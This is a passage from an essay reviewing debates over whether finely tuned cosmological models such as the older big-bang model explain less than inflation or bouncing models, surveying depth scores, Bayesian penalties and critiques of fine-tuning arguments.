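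In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) replies to Juhl's argument and accepts that improbability alone does not make an event call for explanation. If a monkey typed the 5020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*, that string would be no less probable than any other of the same length. We would still look for an explanation, because the result would be far more likely if, say, someone had interfered. Fumagalli adds that intelligent life has a special value, which would explain why people ask about life and not about a pebble in the garden.

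Neither reason gives much support to the claim about depth. The first concerns which hypothesis to believe, whereas Azhar and Loeb compare explanations on the assumption that they are correct. The second does not apply to the flatness of space or the balance of a pencil.

The *Zygon* article also contains a case that supports Azhar and Loeb. In 1734 Daniel Bernoulli noticed that the orbits of the six known planets lay within seven degrees of one another, and calculated the odds of this happening by chance as about one in 371,000. Astronomers now explain the alignment by the rotating disc of gas and dust from which the planets formed. The article concludes that features can look like coincidences when a theory is too narrow. But the newer explanation is also less sensitive to how the individual planets started. Even if we expect sensitivity in physics generally, a particular instance of it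 can still point to a missing mechanism.

### What people prefer

Nadya Vasilyeva, Thomas Blanchard and Tania Lombrozo tested whether people care about stability. They presented the work in 2016 and published three experiments in 2018 as *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*. They had to separate stability from the strength of a cause. For example, a plant might raise the risk of an illness by 40 percentage points in every animal that eats it, or by 80 points in half of them and not at all in the rest. The average effect is the same in both cases, but only the first relationship is stable.

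In the first experiment, people were more willing to accept causal and explanatory claims about stable relationships than about unstable ones of equal overall strength. The second experiment showed that this preference did not come from how many actual cases a claim applied to. The third provided evidence that people may also see stable relationships as better guides to action. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the usual measures of causal strength are averages, so they cannot account for such a preference.

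These results support the claim that people value breadth in explanations, but they do not directly support a preference for outcomes that are insensitive to their causes. The experiments varied the background conditions under which a cause had its effect. They did not test whether a cause explains more when changing it makes no difference to the outcome. The results therefore support Azhar and Loeb's view only where a parameter is part of the background.

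A preference for stable explanations also does not show by itself that they are better, since people might be mistaken. Blanchard and colleagues offer a reason to think that people are not mistaken, drawing on a theory by Lombrozo and the psychologist Susan Carey. On this theory, one of the main purposes of causal explanation is to find patterns that we can use to predict or control what happens in new situations. A doctor who will see many patients therefore has good reason to prefer a relationship that holds for most of them. Cosmologists who explain why space is flat cannot apply the explanation to another universe, so they would need a different reason to prefer a stable one.

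## Tuned laws and dependence on distant scales

Azhar and Loeb compute their depth score D by varying a model's parameters but never its equations. A modeller can therefore raise the score by building a special parameter value into a law, for example by stipulating that space is exactly flat. Wolf and Thébault argue that an explanation is also shallower if it uses special laws or relies on physics at sizes or energies far from those of the thing explained. They apply this idea to two rival accounts of the early universe, inflation and a bounce from an earlier period of contraction.

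### Three dimensions of depth

Wolf and Thébault hold that explanatory depth has several dimensions, at least three of which matter in cosmology. One is freedom from tuned initial conditions, which they take from Azhar and Loeb. They illustrate it with a system that settles into the same equilibrium from many starting states.

Another dimension of depth is freedom from tuned dynamics, which concerns changes to the law instead of the starting state. An explanation is deeper in this dimension if a wider range of similar laws would give nearly the same observable. Their example is the behaviour of materials near a critical point. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks towards zero, following the same mathematical rule as the magnetization of certain magnets. The forces between the particles differ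 greatly in the two cases, but a technique called the renormalization group shows that most of the differences stop mattering.

The last is autonomy. An explanation is autonomous if it would still hold if our laws failed at scales very different from that of the thing explained. In fluid mechanics, the standard example, an engineer can calculate the flow of water through a pipe from its density and viscosity, and the answer would be the same for many different kinds of molecule. An explanation of large things by small ones can also be autonomous, and becomes shallow only if it needs highly specific assumptions about the small scale.

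Wolf and Thébault value all three dimensions because each would let an explanation hold in more possible circumstances. They add that a lack of autonomy is especially worrying when physicists can only speculate about the distant scale. Like their appeal to reliability, this is a reason to doubt such an explanation rather than to consider it shallow.

### Flattening space by contraction

In both accounts, a field that fills space drives the change in size. What matters is the ratio of the field's pressure to its energy density,

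w = (K − V)/(K + V),

where K is the energy of the field's motion and V its potential energy. During inflation V is much larger than K, so w is close to −1. In the bouncing models that Wolf and Thébault consider, the field rolls into a region where V is negative and almost cancels K. If K is 10 and V is −9, for instance, w is 19.

The deviation from flatness, |1 − Ω|, is proportional to 1/(a²H²), where a is the scale factor and H the rate of expansion. Inflation reduces it by making a grow. During a slow contraction a shrinks, which by itself would make the deviation larger, but the size of H rises much faster. The deviation then varies as

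a^(2ε − 2), with ε = (3/2)(1 + w).

For w = 19 the exponent is 58, so shrinking space by a factor of eight flattens it as much as sixty e-folds of inflation, which stretch space by a factor of 10²⁶.

Inflation and slow contraction also help explain why opposite sides of the sky have almost the same temperature, although in the older big-bang model no signal could have passed between them. Each process gives these regions a shared causal past and smooths out initial irregularities. Wolf and Thébault conclude that both accounts greatly reduce the tuning of initial conditions, so they differ little on this dimension.

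### What a bounce requires

The bouncing models have difficulty turning contraction into expansion. The Hubble rate H is negative while space contracts and positive while it expands, so it has to rise in between. In general relativity, once space is nearly flat, H changes at a rate proportional to −(ρ + p), where ρ is the energy density and p is the pressure. For ordinary matter and fields, ρ + p is never negative, so H can only fall or stay constant.

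A bounce needs something that breaks this rule. The obvious candidates are severely unstable because their energy has no lower limit, so they could produce negative-energy states without end. Theorists avoid this instability by modifying gravity or giving the field unusual kinetic terms, but only particular choices work.

The density fluctuations that grew into galaxies are harder to explain in a contracting universe. Cosmologists describe them by a spectral index n_s, which is 1 if the fluctuations are equally strong at all sizes. The Planck satellite measured 0.9649 ± 0.0042. Inflation gives a value close to 1 without special adjustment, because it stretches quantum ripples in the field in nearly the same way throughout. In a contracting universe, the kind of ripple that grows will fade once expansion begins, and the kind that would grow during expansion has already faded. Modellers therefore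 add a second field or specify how the ripples pass through the bounce.

Wolf and Thébault conclude that inflation offers a deeper explanation than a bounce with respect to dynamics. They cite Andrei Linde, one of inflation's founders, who wrote in 1983 that its main results were "almost model-independent". Inflation needs some tuning to match the data, whereas a bounce needs tuning to be physically possible at all.

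The contrast is fair, but the number of working models is weak evidence for it, because that number partly reflects how much effort each idea has received. Theorists have catalogued at least 74 single-field versions of inflation, and far fewer people have worked on bounces.

### Ripples shorter than the Planck length

Inflation does worse on autonomy. Physicists expect general relativity and ordinary quantum field theory to fail below the Planck length, which is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. If inflation took place at an energy of about 10¹⁵ GeV, as theorists usually assume, and lasted 80 e-folds, anything one Planck length across at the start would now be larger than the visible universe. Every ripple that astronomers observe would then have begun shorter than the Planck length, where the equations used to describe it do not apply. Physicists call this the trans-Planckian problem.

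Jérôme Martin and Robert Brandenberger tested whether unknown physics at very short lengths matters by altering the relation between a ripple's wavelength and its frequency at those lengths and recalculating the fluctuations. The usual prediction holds for alterations that leave conditions changing slowly compared with the ripple's oscillation. For others, the fluctuations can be too strong at small sizes to agree with observation.

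Wolf and Thébault compare this with the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted black holes would emit. That radiation can also be traced to wavelengths below the Planck length, but under plausible conditions similar alterations leave its spectrum almost unchanged. Its explanation is therefore autonomous even though it connects very different scales. The trouble with inflation is that it is sensitive to the small scale, not merely that it involves one.

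Some physicists argue that the problem is less serious, because one can reasonably assume that each ripple was in its lowest-energy state when it became long enough for known physics to apply. Wolf and Thébault reply that this replaces an assumption about laws with one about initial conditions, and still depends on the Planck scale. Bouncing models largely avoid the problem, because if the bounce happens at the energies typical of inflation, the ripples we observe were never shorter than about a millimetre.

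### Inflation without the Planck scale

One proposal would protect inflation by forbidding the problem. The trans-Planckian censorship conjecture, which has links to string theory, states that no ripple can grow from the Planck length to beyond the Hubble length, 1/H in units where the speed of light is 1. In symbols,

(a_f/a_i) ℓ_P < 1/H_f,

where ℓ_P is the Planck length and the letters i and f mark the beginning and end of inflation.

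If inflation occurs at 10¹⁵ GeV, this limit allows only about 18 e-folds, far short of the number required. At 10⁸ GeV it allows about 50, and just over 40 are enough because space has expanded less since inflation ended. Wolf and Thébault therefore report that inflation would have to occur at about 10⁸ GeV.

The law must then be more finely tuned. With so little energy available, the field can produce fluctuations of the observed size only if its potential is almost perfectly flat. By the standard formula, the potential's height can change by only about two parts in 10¹⁷ as the field changes by one Planck mass. The limits are weaker for inflation with several fields, which some theorists consider more realistic.

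### Why the dimensions have no common scale

Wolf and Thébault summarize the comparison in a table, which in words reads as follows:

| Dimension of depth | Inflation | Inflation with censorship | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of tuned initial conditions | Yes or no | Yes | Yes |
| Free of tuned dynamics | No or yes | No | No |
| Autonomous | No | Yes | Yes |

The double entries are there because the assumption about the Planck scale can be put in different places. If it is made part of the laws, inflation still has an advantage on initial conditions but no longer has one on dynamics.

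Counting rows in the table would favour the bounce, though most cosmologists prefer inflation. The bounce matches inflation with censorship in every row, and it beats ordinary inflation on autonomy without doing worse elsewhere if the assumption is built into the laws. But the table's yes-or-no entries don't show how much tuning each account needs, and the modified gravity of a bounce may be far more special than anything inflation requires.

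Quantifying this would help, but Wolf and Thébault decline to do so. Modal robustness is hard to quantify in general, and harder still for laws. A parameter's possible values at least lie along an axis, whereas any space of possible laws would depend on what theorists currently consider possible and would change with their theories. Finding a justified measure on that space is presumably intractable.

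They conclude that there is no fact of the matter about whether inflation or a bounce is deeper overall. Each theorist's preference reflects an attitude to building future models. Favouring autonomy gives a theorist a restricted set of laws to work with, while accepting a link to the Planck scale offers a possible way to test physics that no accelerator can reach.

### Trading a tuned number for a tuned law

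The size of the density fluctuations, about one part in 100,000, shows that an exchange can bring no gain. The older model assumes this size as an initial condition. If the size could have been anything from 0 to 1, and doubling it counts as a significant change, Azhar and Loeb's formula gives G = 4.7 and D = 0.18.

In a simple version of inflation, the potential is V = ½m²φ², and the amplitude of the fluctuations is proportional to m, which has to be about a millionth of the Planck mass. If m could have been anything up to the Planck mass, G is 5.7 and D is 0.15. Inflation explains where the fluctuations come from and why they are similar at all length scales, but it accounts for their small amplitude only by assuming a small m. Inflation is slightly behind on amplitude, although the same score puts it far ahead on flatness.

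Loeb had earlier made a broader version of this complaint with Anna Ijjas and Paul Steinhardt. Their *Inflationary paradigm in trouble after Planck2013* (2013) argued that the satellite's data disfavoured the simplest potentials. The data favoured "plateau" potentials, which are nearly level over a wide range. Their *Inflationary schism after Planck2013* (2014) added that plateau potentials need more parameters and more tuning than the simplest ones, and produce less inflation.

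They also found that inflation on a plateau requires more special initial conditions. The plateau's energy density is about 10¹² times lower than the Planck density, at which the simplest models can begin inflating. If radiation fills the universe while it cools to that level, the Hubble length grows a millionfold but a smooth patch of space grows only a thousandfold. The patch must therefore begin a thousand Hubble lengths across, with a billion times the volume that the simplest potentials require.

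Guth, Kaiser and Nomura (2013) replied in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013* by considering a patch with saddle-like curvature. Such a patch soon expands in step with the Hubble length, so it can begin just one Hubble length across. Even if irregularities spread into it from outside at the speed of light, an initial size of 13.9 Hubble lengths is enough. Ijjas and colleagues answered that this argument assumes a patch that is already uniform and has the right curvature. The disagreement is therefore about conditions before inflation, which inflation was supposed to make unimportant.

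Guth and colleagues also rejected the idea that a single period of inflation must reach back to the Planck scale. They expect a potential with many valleys, where the field could have rested in one and then tunnelled out. The resulting bubble would be uniform, and inflation on a plateau could follow. Ijjas and colleagues had objected that such features serve "the purpose of turning an unlikely model into a likely one". Guth and colleagues answered that string theory gives independent reasons to expect them.

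Independent support is the right test for telling a richer law from one contrived to fit. String theory offers only limited support here because it is itself speculative. Ijjas and colleagues warn against too much freedom, since a potential with one field and only three parameters can match any values of the standard cosmological observables.

The reply is stronger on the duration of inflation. Guth and colleagues cite an estimate that galaxies could not form with fewer than about 59.5 e-folds, and they put the number needed for the observed flatness at about 62. They also cite arguments that the probability of long inflation falls only as a power of the number of e-folds, N. If it falls as 1/N², a universe with enough inflation for galaxies has a 96 per cent chance of having enough for the observed flatness. If it falls as 1/N⁴, the chance is 88 per cent. The duration then needs little tuning,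 though only among universes that contain galaxies.

Guth and colleagues object in principle to judging inflation by ideas about the Planck scale. They point out that we do not reject Darwinian evolution for leaving the origin of life unexplained. They maintain that inflation's predictions do not require knowledge of Planck-scale physics, which is a claim of autonomy. The claim is convincing for flatness, which depends only on how much space expanded, but much less secure for the density fluctuations because of the trans-Planckian problem.

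### How easily inflation starts

In *Effective field theories as a novel probe of fine-tuning of cosmic inflation*, Azhar tries to clarify this dispute by separating three problems: too many models fit the data, inflation might itself need a special start, and some versions produce a multiverse in which nobody knows how to calculate probabilities. Azhar considers the need for a special start the most pressing.

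In 2014 Grant Remmen and Sean Carroll found that nearly all histories of flat, uniform universes that start at the Planck density inflate enough if the potential is ½m²φ². They found the opposite for a cosine-shaped potential with parameters that fit the data. So the initial conditions can be free of tuning only if the law is of the right kind.

Azhar proposed using an effective field theory of inflation, which doesn't assume a potential and describes anything that acts as a single clock counting down to the end of inflation. Let x be the share of the total energy that, in ordinary models, comes from the field's motion, and y the share from its potential. Then x + y = 1, and the expansion accelerates exactly when x is below one third.

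Azhar and David Kaiser had used this framework in 2018 to follow universes that start with x at least as large as y, a condition that does not favour inflation. Many still inflated by 60 e-folds or more. This much inflation was more likely when kinetic energy dominated less at the start, and when Azhar and Kaiser gave less weight to extreme rates of change in the potential energy.

The result is encouraging, but it also shows that tuning is hard to remove from the law. To make the equations solvable, Azhar and Kaiser had to fix a quantity that describes how the potential energy changes over time, and Azhar accepts that it is unclear what justifies such a choice. The probability distribution was also ad hoc, and every universe in the study was already uniform and flat, two of the features that inflation was meant to explain. Azhar therefore presents the framework as a promising method and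 leaves open whether inflation is finely tuned.

### Narrower limits on the potential

Measurements have continued to rule out possible laws. A comparison of the 74 catalogued potentials with Planck's 2013 data favoured 15 of them, or nine after a penalty for complexity. The potential ½m²φ², for which inflation starts so easily, predicts gravitational waves stronger than current limits allow. Chowdhury, Martin and colleagues (2019) nevertheless concluded in *Inflation after Planck* that the satellite's data had strengthened the case for inflation, although important questions remained open.

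One surviving plateau model, which Alexei Starobinsky proposed in 1980, matched Planck's results very well. It predicts a spectral index of about 1 − 2/N, where N is now the number of e-folds between the formation of the observed ripples and the end of inflation. For N = 60, the index is 0.967. In 2025 the Atacama Cosmology Telescope collaboration combined its data with Planck's and DESI's and found 0.974 ± 0.003, about two standard errors higher. To match the central value, N would have to be about 77, more than the usual histories of the universe allow. The evidence against the model is still modest, because the shift comes largely from DESI's distances, which are in some tension with the background radiation. Without DESI's data, the combined radiation data give about 0.968.

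The 2026 hint of slightly curved space from DESI could also exclude models in which inflation lasts much longer than 60 e-folds.

On Wolf and Thébault's definition, each such result makes the dynamics of inflation more finely tuned, because fewer laws reproduce what astronomers see. They reply that such tuning can be desirable, since it directs attention to the models most likely to succeed. If so, tuned dynamics are not always a defect, and the dimension has the same weakness as D, which falls as data improve even for a true model.

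### Loeb on both sides

In the Scientific American essay *The Simple Truth about Physics*, Loeb wrote that more finely tuned theories have less explanatory power, and that the paper with Azhar had quantified this. Loeb applied the point to cosmologists who "reverse-engineer flexible theories like cosmic inflation" by adding parameters to fit new data.

That is a surprising use of the paper, in which Azhar and Loeb conclude that inflation explains flatness more deeply than the model it replaced. But the two positions are compatible. Inflation can explain flatness better than the older model and still lose depth as theorists adjust its potential to fit the fluctuations. *Cosmic Inflation* supports the worry about flexibility: inflation predicts the general pattern of the fluctuations, but whatever their measured strength or finer details, some version of inflation could fit them.

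The paper does not quantify that worry, because its calculation for inflation includes no potential and no parameters added to fit new data. A score for the theory Loeb criticizes would have to include the potential's parameters. A full comparison would also have to account for the choice of potential, which neither Azhar and Loeb nor Wolf and Thébault offer a way to measure.

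## Whether the fault is one of explanation, of probability, or no fault

Loeb's complaint about theories that gain parameters to fit new data could mean that such theories are less likely to be true, that they explain less even if they are true, or that they are a sign physicists should look for something better. Azhar and Loeb's thesis concerns explanation, but other physicists and philosophers think the problem with fine-tuning is one of probability or research strategy, and some see no problem.

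### Fine-tuning as improbability

Statisticians who compare models by Bayesian methods penalize a finely tuned model without setting out to do so. They calculate how probable each model made the data before anyone knew the values of its parameters. For a model M with one parameter p, this is

P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | p, M) P(p | M) dp,

where P(p | M) is the weight that each parameter value has beforehand. Suppose that all values in a range of length Δ have equal weight. Suppose also that the data have probability q if p lies in a suitable interval of length δ, and are practically impossible otherwise. Then

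P(data | M) = q × δ/Δ = q × 10^(−G),

because G is log₁₀(Δ/δ). A rival that gives the data probability q whatever the value of its parameter has no such factor. If the two models were equally plausible at first, the tuned one is now 10^G times less probable than its rival. The factor is 100 for the radio and about 10²³ for the pencil on its tip. If the weights are unequal, the penalty is 10 to the power of the probabilistic version of G that Azhar and Loeb proposed. Fowlie and Herrera's Bayes factor is the counterpart for local sensitivity.

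This penalty accounts for much of the dissatisfaction with the pencil. We naturally object to the lucky start because we don't believe it happened. Anyone who saw a pencil stand on its point for five seconds would suspect a hidden wire. Even if only one such pencil in a million had a wire, the wire would still be about 10¹⁷ times more probable than a lucky start.

With one parameter, the depth score D = 1/(1 + G) always ranks models in the same order as the Bayesian penalty. With several parameters, the penalty is the product of the usable fractions, provided that all values have equal weight and each parameter's suitable interval does not depend on the others. Azhar and Loeb's general formula allows this same product as a depth score, when f(1 + G) is 10^G. Their preferred formula differs from the Bayesian penalty mainly in how heavily it penalizes extra parameters compared with extreme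 tuning of a single one.

### Sensitive but not improbable

An outcome can be sensitive to a parameter without being improbable. Whether a tossed coin lands heads, for example, depends delicately on how fast it spins. Suppose the possible rates of spin divide into 100 equal bands that alternate between heads and tails. The band around the actual rate is a hundredth of the range, so G is 2 and D is 1/3, the same as for the radio. But half of all rates give heads, so the Bayesian penalty is only a factor of two.

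No one thinks the physics of coins needs replacing. Similarly, D was zero for the long-run average of repeated doubling, even though almost every starting number gives the same average and there is no Bayesian penalty. These cases suggest that physicists object to a tuned model because so few values would work, rather than because a small change would spoil the result. Azhar and Loeb could still maintain that the explanation of why the coin landed heads is shallow. This is partly right, since an exact rate of spin does leave the result looking like an accident.

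Bayesian comparison also takes account of how well each model fits, which D does not do once a model is within the chosen bounds. This removes the odd result that the true model in the sampling test became shallower as the data improved. Between ten thousand and ten million samples, the usable range of the true model's parameter shrinks by a factor of about 32, and the model's penalty grows by the same factor. But it would still easily beat a false rival that gives each sample a probability typically 0.1 per cent lower, because the rival's fit would be worse by a factor of about 22,000 after ten thousand samples and by more than 10⁴³⁰⁰ after ten million.

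Suppose we knew for certain that the pencil had started within 10⁻²³ radians of balance. The penalty would no longer matter, because we would already know the explanation was true. Azhar and Loeb's thesis concerns this situation, since they compare explanations that they assume are correct. We could still ask why the tilt was so small, but that would be asking for an explanation of something else. We could also still say that the pencil would have fallen from almost any other start. This is a fact about the pencil, not about our knowledge, and it is what remains of the depth diagnosis once we no longer doubt that the explanation is true.

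So fragility, if it is a fault, is a separate one from improbability. But physicists are rarely certain that a finely tuned model is true, and when they complain about tuning, they usually also doubt the model to some degree.

### Probabilities that may not exist

The Bayesian penalty depends on the weights at least as much as D does. If all initial values of Ω up to 10 have equal weight, the flatness of space favours 65 e-folds of inflation over the older big-bang model by a factor of about 10⁵³. If instead the logarithm of Ω's initial deviation from 1 has equal weight at all values between −60 and 0, the factor is about 8, just short of the usual threshold for strong evidence.

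Some philosophers and physicists doubt that any weights are justified. McCoy (2015), in *Does inflation solve the hot big bang model's fine-tuning problems?*, considered various things cosmologists might mean by calling the older model finely tuned, and found no unproblematic interpretation on which inflation solves the problem. Improbability is the obvious interpretation, but it needs a probability distribution over universes, and the natural measure often doesn't provide one. *Comment on Inflation and Alternative Cosmology* finds that, in one simple family of universes, those that inflate and those that don't both have infinite total weight, so the probability of inflation is undefined. *Theoretical Cosmology* (2019) calls the claim that inflation predicts flatness "absolutely meaningless" without a suitable measure.

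The same doubt applies to arguments that flatness is not a problem. Carroll and others argued that nearly all uniform universes are flat under the natural measure. McCoy (2017) replied in *Can typicality arguments dissolve cosmology's flatness problem?* that they misinterpret what is typical, and that this measure alone supports no conclusion about flatness.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder generalized the objection in *Screams for Explanation*. However odd a number looks, it is unlikely only relative to a probability distribution. We cannot infer that distribution from observation, because we have measured only one value of each constant of nature. Assuming that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely is itself a choice of distribution.

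If Hossenfelder is right, physicists cannot call a model improbable merely because it is finely tuned. The objection also undermines the exact values of D, because D weights parameter values as a uniform distribution would. It does not affect the claim that the pencil would have fallen if its initial tilt had been slightly larger, since that follows from the law of motion alone.

Fumagalli defends the use of probabilities, though only for the claim that the universe is fine-tuned for life. Physics often limits how large a constant can be, so the range need not be infinite. Even if it is, probabilities can include infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Each of infinitely many possibilities can then have some chance without the total exceeding 1. Fumagalli also treats the probabilities as degrees of belief that the evidence supports, not as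 facts about how universes arise. The argument then needs no exact figures, only the judgement that a life-permitting universe would be much less likely by chance than on some alternative, such as a future theory that fixes the constants.

Fumagalli adds that critics who reject all such judgements would also have to reject much accepted work in cosmology and statistical mechanics. This is a fair reply to critics who demand certainty about the weights, but it helps less with flatness than with fine-tuning for life. A rough judgement is enough when the plausible weightings agree about which hypothesis the evidence favours. Under a uniform weighting of Ω, flatness strongly favours inflation, but under Carroll and Tam's weighting it gives inflation no advantage.

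### Facts that need no explanation

Every explanation takes something for granted, so a defender of a tuned model can say that its parameter values are simply facts. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (Wolf and Duerr 2023), a paper on the reasons for working on inflation, presents this view before suggesting an alternative. Scientists usually choose initial conditions just to match what they observe, and geologists do much the same when they reconstruct the past. With a suitable starting density, the older big-bang model describes the later universe well. Guth similarly accepted that the sky's uniform temperature does not contradict the older model, because that model assumes a uniform beginning.

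*In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* observes that the older model gives no reason for distant regions of the sky to have equal temperatures, since they could not have influenced one another. But that alone is no reason to expect their temperatures to differ. Calling the match a problem requires some positive expectation about the early universe.

The philosopher John Norton applied the idea of brute facts to the constants that permit life, writing that "some things just are the way they are". Fumagalli replies that even if some facts have no explanation, it does not follow that the values of these constants are among them. An explanation would also reduce the number of facts that science has to accept without one.

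Fumagalli also gives the example of a die that lands ten sixes in a row. As with the monkey that types Dante, it would be unreasonable to insist that the result is just a fact, because a weighted die would have made it far more likely.

### Violated expectations

The philosopher Dan Baras has asked more generally which facts call for an explanation. As Wolf and Duerr present the answer, a fact calls for one if it belongs to an extraordinary type, meaning a type that is striking in light of what we already know. They derive two principles from this. The first is that a fact is finely tuned if and only if it belongs to an extraordinary type. The second is that a theory that explains a finely tuned fact deserves further work more than a theory that does not, provided neither has a more serious defect.

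This definition does not mention parameters or sensitivity, and it works well in cases that are awkward for D. Under it, a coin landing heads is an ordinary outcome, even though the result is sensitive to the spin, while ten sixes in a row and a pencil standing on its tip are extraordinary.

Wolf and Duerr argue that a flat universe is extraordinary too, because general relativity makes any slight curvature grow. They think this judgement can be qualitative and needs no probability distribution. That avoids the problem of undefined probabilities, but only by relying on expectations about which experts disagree. Carroll, for example, works with the same theory and thinks we should expect a flat universe.

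Much also depends on how we sort facts into types, as the early universe shows. Its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same on a large scale, was extremely low. In *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?*, Carroll puts it at about 10⁸⁸, when the same region could have had 10¹²², and regards this as real fine-tuning. Wolf and Duerr report that by Baras's criterion the low-entropy beginning does not call for an explanation. They classify microscopic states by the large-scale condition each produces, and most of the initial states they consider lead to entropy that never decreases. Baras also denies that fine-tuning for life calls for an explanation. Wolf and Duerr respond that the tuning of the big-bang model is better understood, since it follows from the theory's own equations.

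Inflation needs special laws, so one could object that it only replaces one extraordinary fact with another. Wolf and Duerr answer that fields of the required kind are fairly ordinary in particle physics. They concede that physicists know little about what the field driving inflation is, which makes this answer tentative.

On this account, the older model's fault is that it does not explain the initial density, which it cites to explain why space is flat today. Inflation explains more facts, which is different from explaining one fact more deeply.

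### Fine-tuning as a clue

In *The Generative Programs Framework*, Waegell, McQueen and Adlam (2023) represent a physical theory as a program, a list of instructions for generating the data. Some of the program's inputs are independent, meaning that they depend on nothing else in it. The program is finely tuned if two or more of these independent inputs match in a surprising way. In the older big-bang model, the initial density and the critical density are independent inputs that almost coincide. In a program with inflation, the density is no longer an input, because inflation drives it towards the critical value.

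This definition also gives sensible answers in earlier examples. The model O = a − b is finely tuned if a and b are independent and nearly equal. The weights of a van loaded and empty are nearly equal too, but they are not independent, so there is no tuning. The mass of the proton is very sensitive to the strength of the strong force, but it is not finely tuned because no two inputs have to match.

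Turning an input into something the program calculates does not always remove the tuning. In the usual calculation, the cosmological constant is the sum of a "bare" value and a contribution from quantum fluctuations that depends on the fourth power of a cut-off scale, and the two have to cancel almost exactly. A theorist could make the cut-off a function of the bare value, chosen so that the sum always stays small. The inputs would no longer need to match, but the numbers in the function would need to be tuned instead.

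Waegell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning is "a subjective heuristic rather than an objective flaw". They cite McCoy's paper on typicality and Hossenfelder's paper, note that no measure can be tested, and infer that nobody can say how surprising a match is. A match can also be a coincidence. The Sun, for example, is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 390 times as far away, so the two look almost the same size from Earth. Astronomers do not expect to find a deeper reason for this. Still, a surprising match is a sensible place to look for a deeper reason. Waegell and colleagues point out that Einstein developed general relativity partly to explain why gravitational and inertial mass are equal.

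Carroll regards fine-tuning as less subjective but puts it to the same use. Any claim of fine-tuning depends on what one would expect. Carroll calls it "a bit defeatist" to refuse to expect anything because we have seen only one universe, since physicists can at least ask whether our universe is typical of the states that the laws allow. To do so, they need a measure and a way to group similar states, because any single state has measure zero. The result is meant to provide clues to a better theory of how universes begin, not to refute an existing one, since no existing theory is reliable.

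Carroll and Tam show how far this use of tuning can differ from judgements of probability. They calculate that inflation occurs in fewer than one in 10^(66,000,000) of the possible histories of the universe. They still consider it "an appealing target" for a future theory of initial conditions, because the theory would only need to produce a small patch of suitable space, which inflation could then enlarge.

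Treating tuning as a clue makes sense, however, only if finely tuned models are more likely than others to have better replacements. The heuristic view therefore depends on a factual claim about how such models have fared. Bialek makes this claim explicitly, writing that "experience suggests" that a model with very precise parameters is missing something.

### Pursuing a theory and accepting it

Deciding to work on a theory is different from believing it. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished the rules for accepting a theory from the much more permissive rules for pursuing one, and Wolf and Duerr use this distinction to defend research on inflation. They compare deciding which theory to pursue to a cost-benefit analysis. A theory with a one-in-ten chance of success can be more worth pursuing than one with a three-in-ten chance if its success would be worth five times as much.

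Wolf and Duerr value explanatory depth for practical reasons. Cosmologists will almost certainly never observe the first moments of the universe directly, so a theory that needs an exact starting value relies on an assumption that nobody can check. If a theory works for many starting values, a small error in the assumed value does not matter. Wolf and Duerr quote McCoy, who describes this preference as "risk reduction in theory construction". They allow that sensitivity to the starting value may not be "an inherent flaw" in an explanation, so their claim is considerably weaker than Azhar and Loeb's.

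The distinction also clarifies physicists' dispute over inflation. When Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb called for a new paradigm, they were at least partly recommending different research. Wolf and Duerr quote a magazine exchange in which Loeb says he does not necessarily consider inflation wrong but wants physicists to take alternatives more seriously. Guth, who disagrees sharply with Loeb about inflation, replies, "I have no disagreement with that", but denies that any current alternative has comparable stature.

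The positions compare as follows:

| Position | Is a finely tuned model less likely to be true? | Does it explain less? | Is a replacement worth seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison | Yes, if the weights are justified | Not addressed | Depends on the possible rivals |
| Azhar and Loeb | Not addressed, since they assume it is correct | Yes | Yes |
| Wolf and Duerr | Left open | Yes | Yes |
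| Waegell and colleagues | No objective answer | Not an objective flaw | Often, but the match may be a coincidence |
| Carroll | Depends on the measure | Not addressed | Yes, as a clue to a better theory |
| Hossenfelder | Not without a probability distribution | Not addressed | Not because of the tuning alone |
| Fumagalli, on life only | Yes, if it leaves the values to chance | It leaves something unexplained | Yes |

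There is more agreement about seeking a less finely tuned model than about anything else in this debate. A physicist can look for one without deciding whether the present model is improbable, shallow or both, so the success of such searches would not by itself show that finely tuned models lack explanatory depth.

### Whether depth is evidence of truth

If inflation explains flatness more deeply than the older model, that might also be a reason to believe it. McCoy (2017) makes a similar argument in *Epistemic Justification and Methodological Luck in Inflationary Cosmology*. He claims that solving explanatory problems of the older model justified inflation even before anyone derived and confirmed new predictions from it. On this view, solving explanatory problems can be a reliable way to make progress.

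Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, is more cautious and applies the philosopher Richard Dawid's method for judging theories that lack direct empirical confirmation. The method combines three kinds of support: scientists have searched hard and found no good alternative, the theory explains things it was not designed to explain, and similar theories have succeeded before. Dawid requires at least two of them, because many past scientific theories explained a great deal but turned out to be false.

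Wolf finds that inflation does very well at unexpected explanation, but that it still has viable alternatives and its links with established physics rest mainly on its explanatory benefits. Wolf contrasts this with cases in which the evidence and well-confirmed theories strongly imply a new theory because they would be inconsistent without it. Wolf concludes that there is not yet a compelling case for confirming inflation in this way.

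Depth in Azhar and Loeb's sense can support belief in a model through the Bayesian penalty. A model that yields the observed result for most parameter values made that result more probable in advance than a model that yields it for very few. But giving the first model extra credit for depth after applying the penalty counts the same advantage twice. Extra credit would need a separate reason to think that models insensitive to their parameter values are true more often.

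An explanation can also be very deep by this standard and still be quite implausible. Fumagalli mentions the hypothesis that an invisible magician chose the ten sixes. If the magician could produce them however the die was thrown, the result would not depend on the throws and D would be 1. The hypothesis that the die is weighted would score lower, because a weighted die usually needs some luck as well, but it is a much better hypothesis because we know that weighted dice exist.

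## How finely tuned models have fared

The advice to look for less finely tuned models relies on Azhar and Loeb's claim that such models have replaced more finely tuned ones in a variety of cases. Their main example is inflation, which replaced the older big-bang model. They mention Copernicus's astronomy, Darwin's theory of common descent and the theory of the strong force only in passing, without calculations. In 2018 they wrote only that such examples "may be interpreted to support" the idea.

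A case supports the claim if the older model was finely tuned and its successor was less so. It supports the claim much more strongly if the tuning was a reason for the change, since models also fail for many other reasons.

### Planets, species and hadrons

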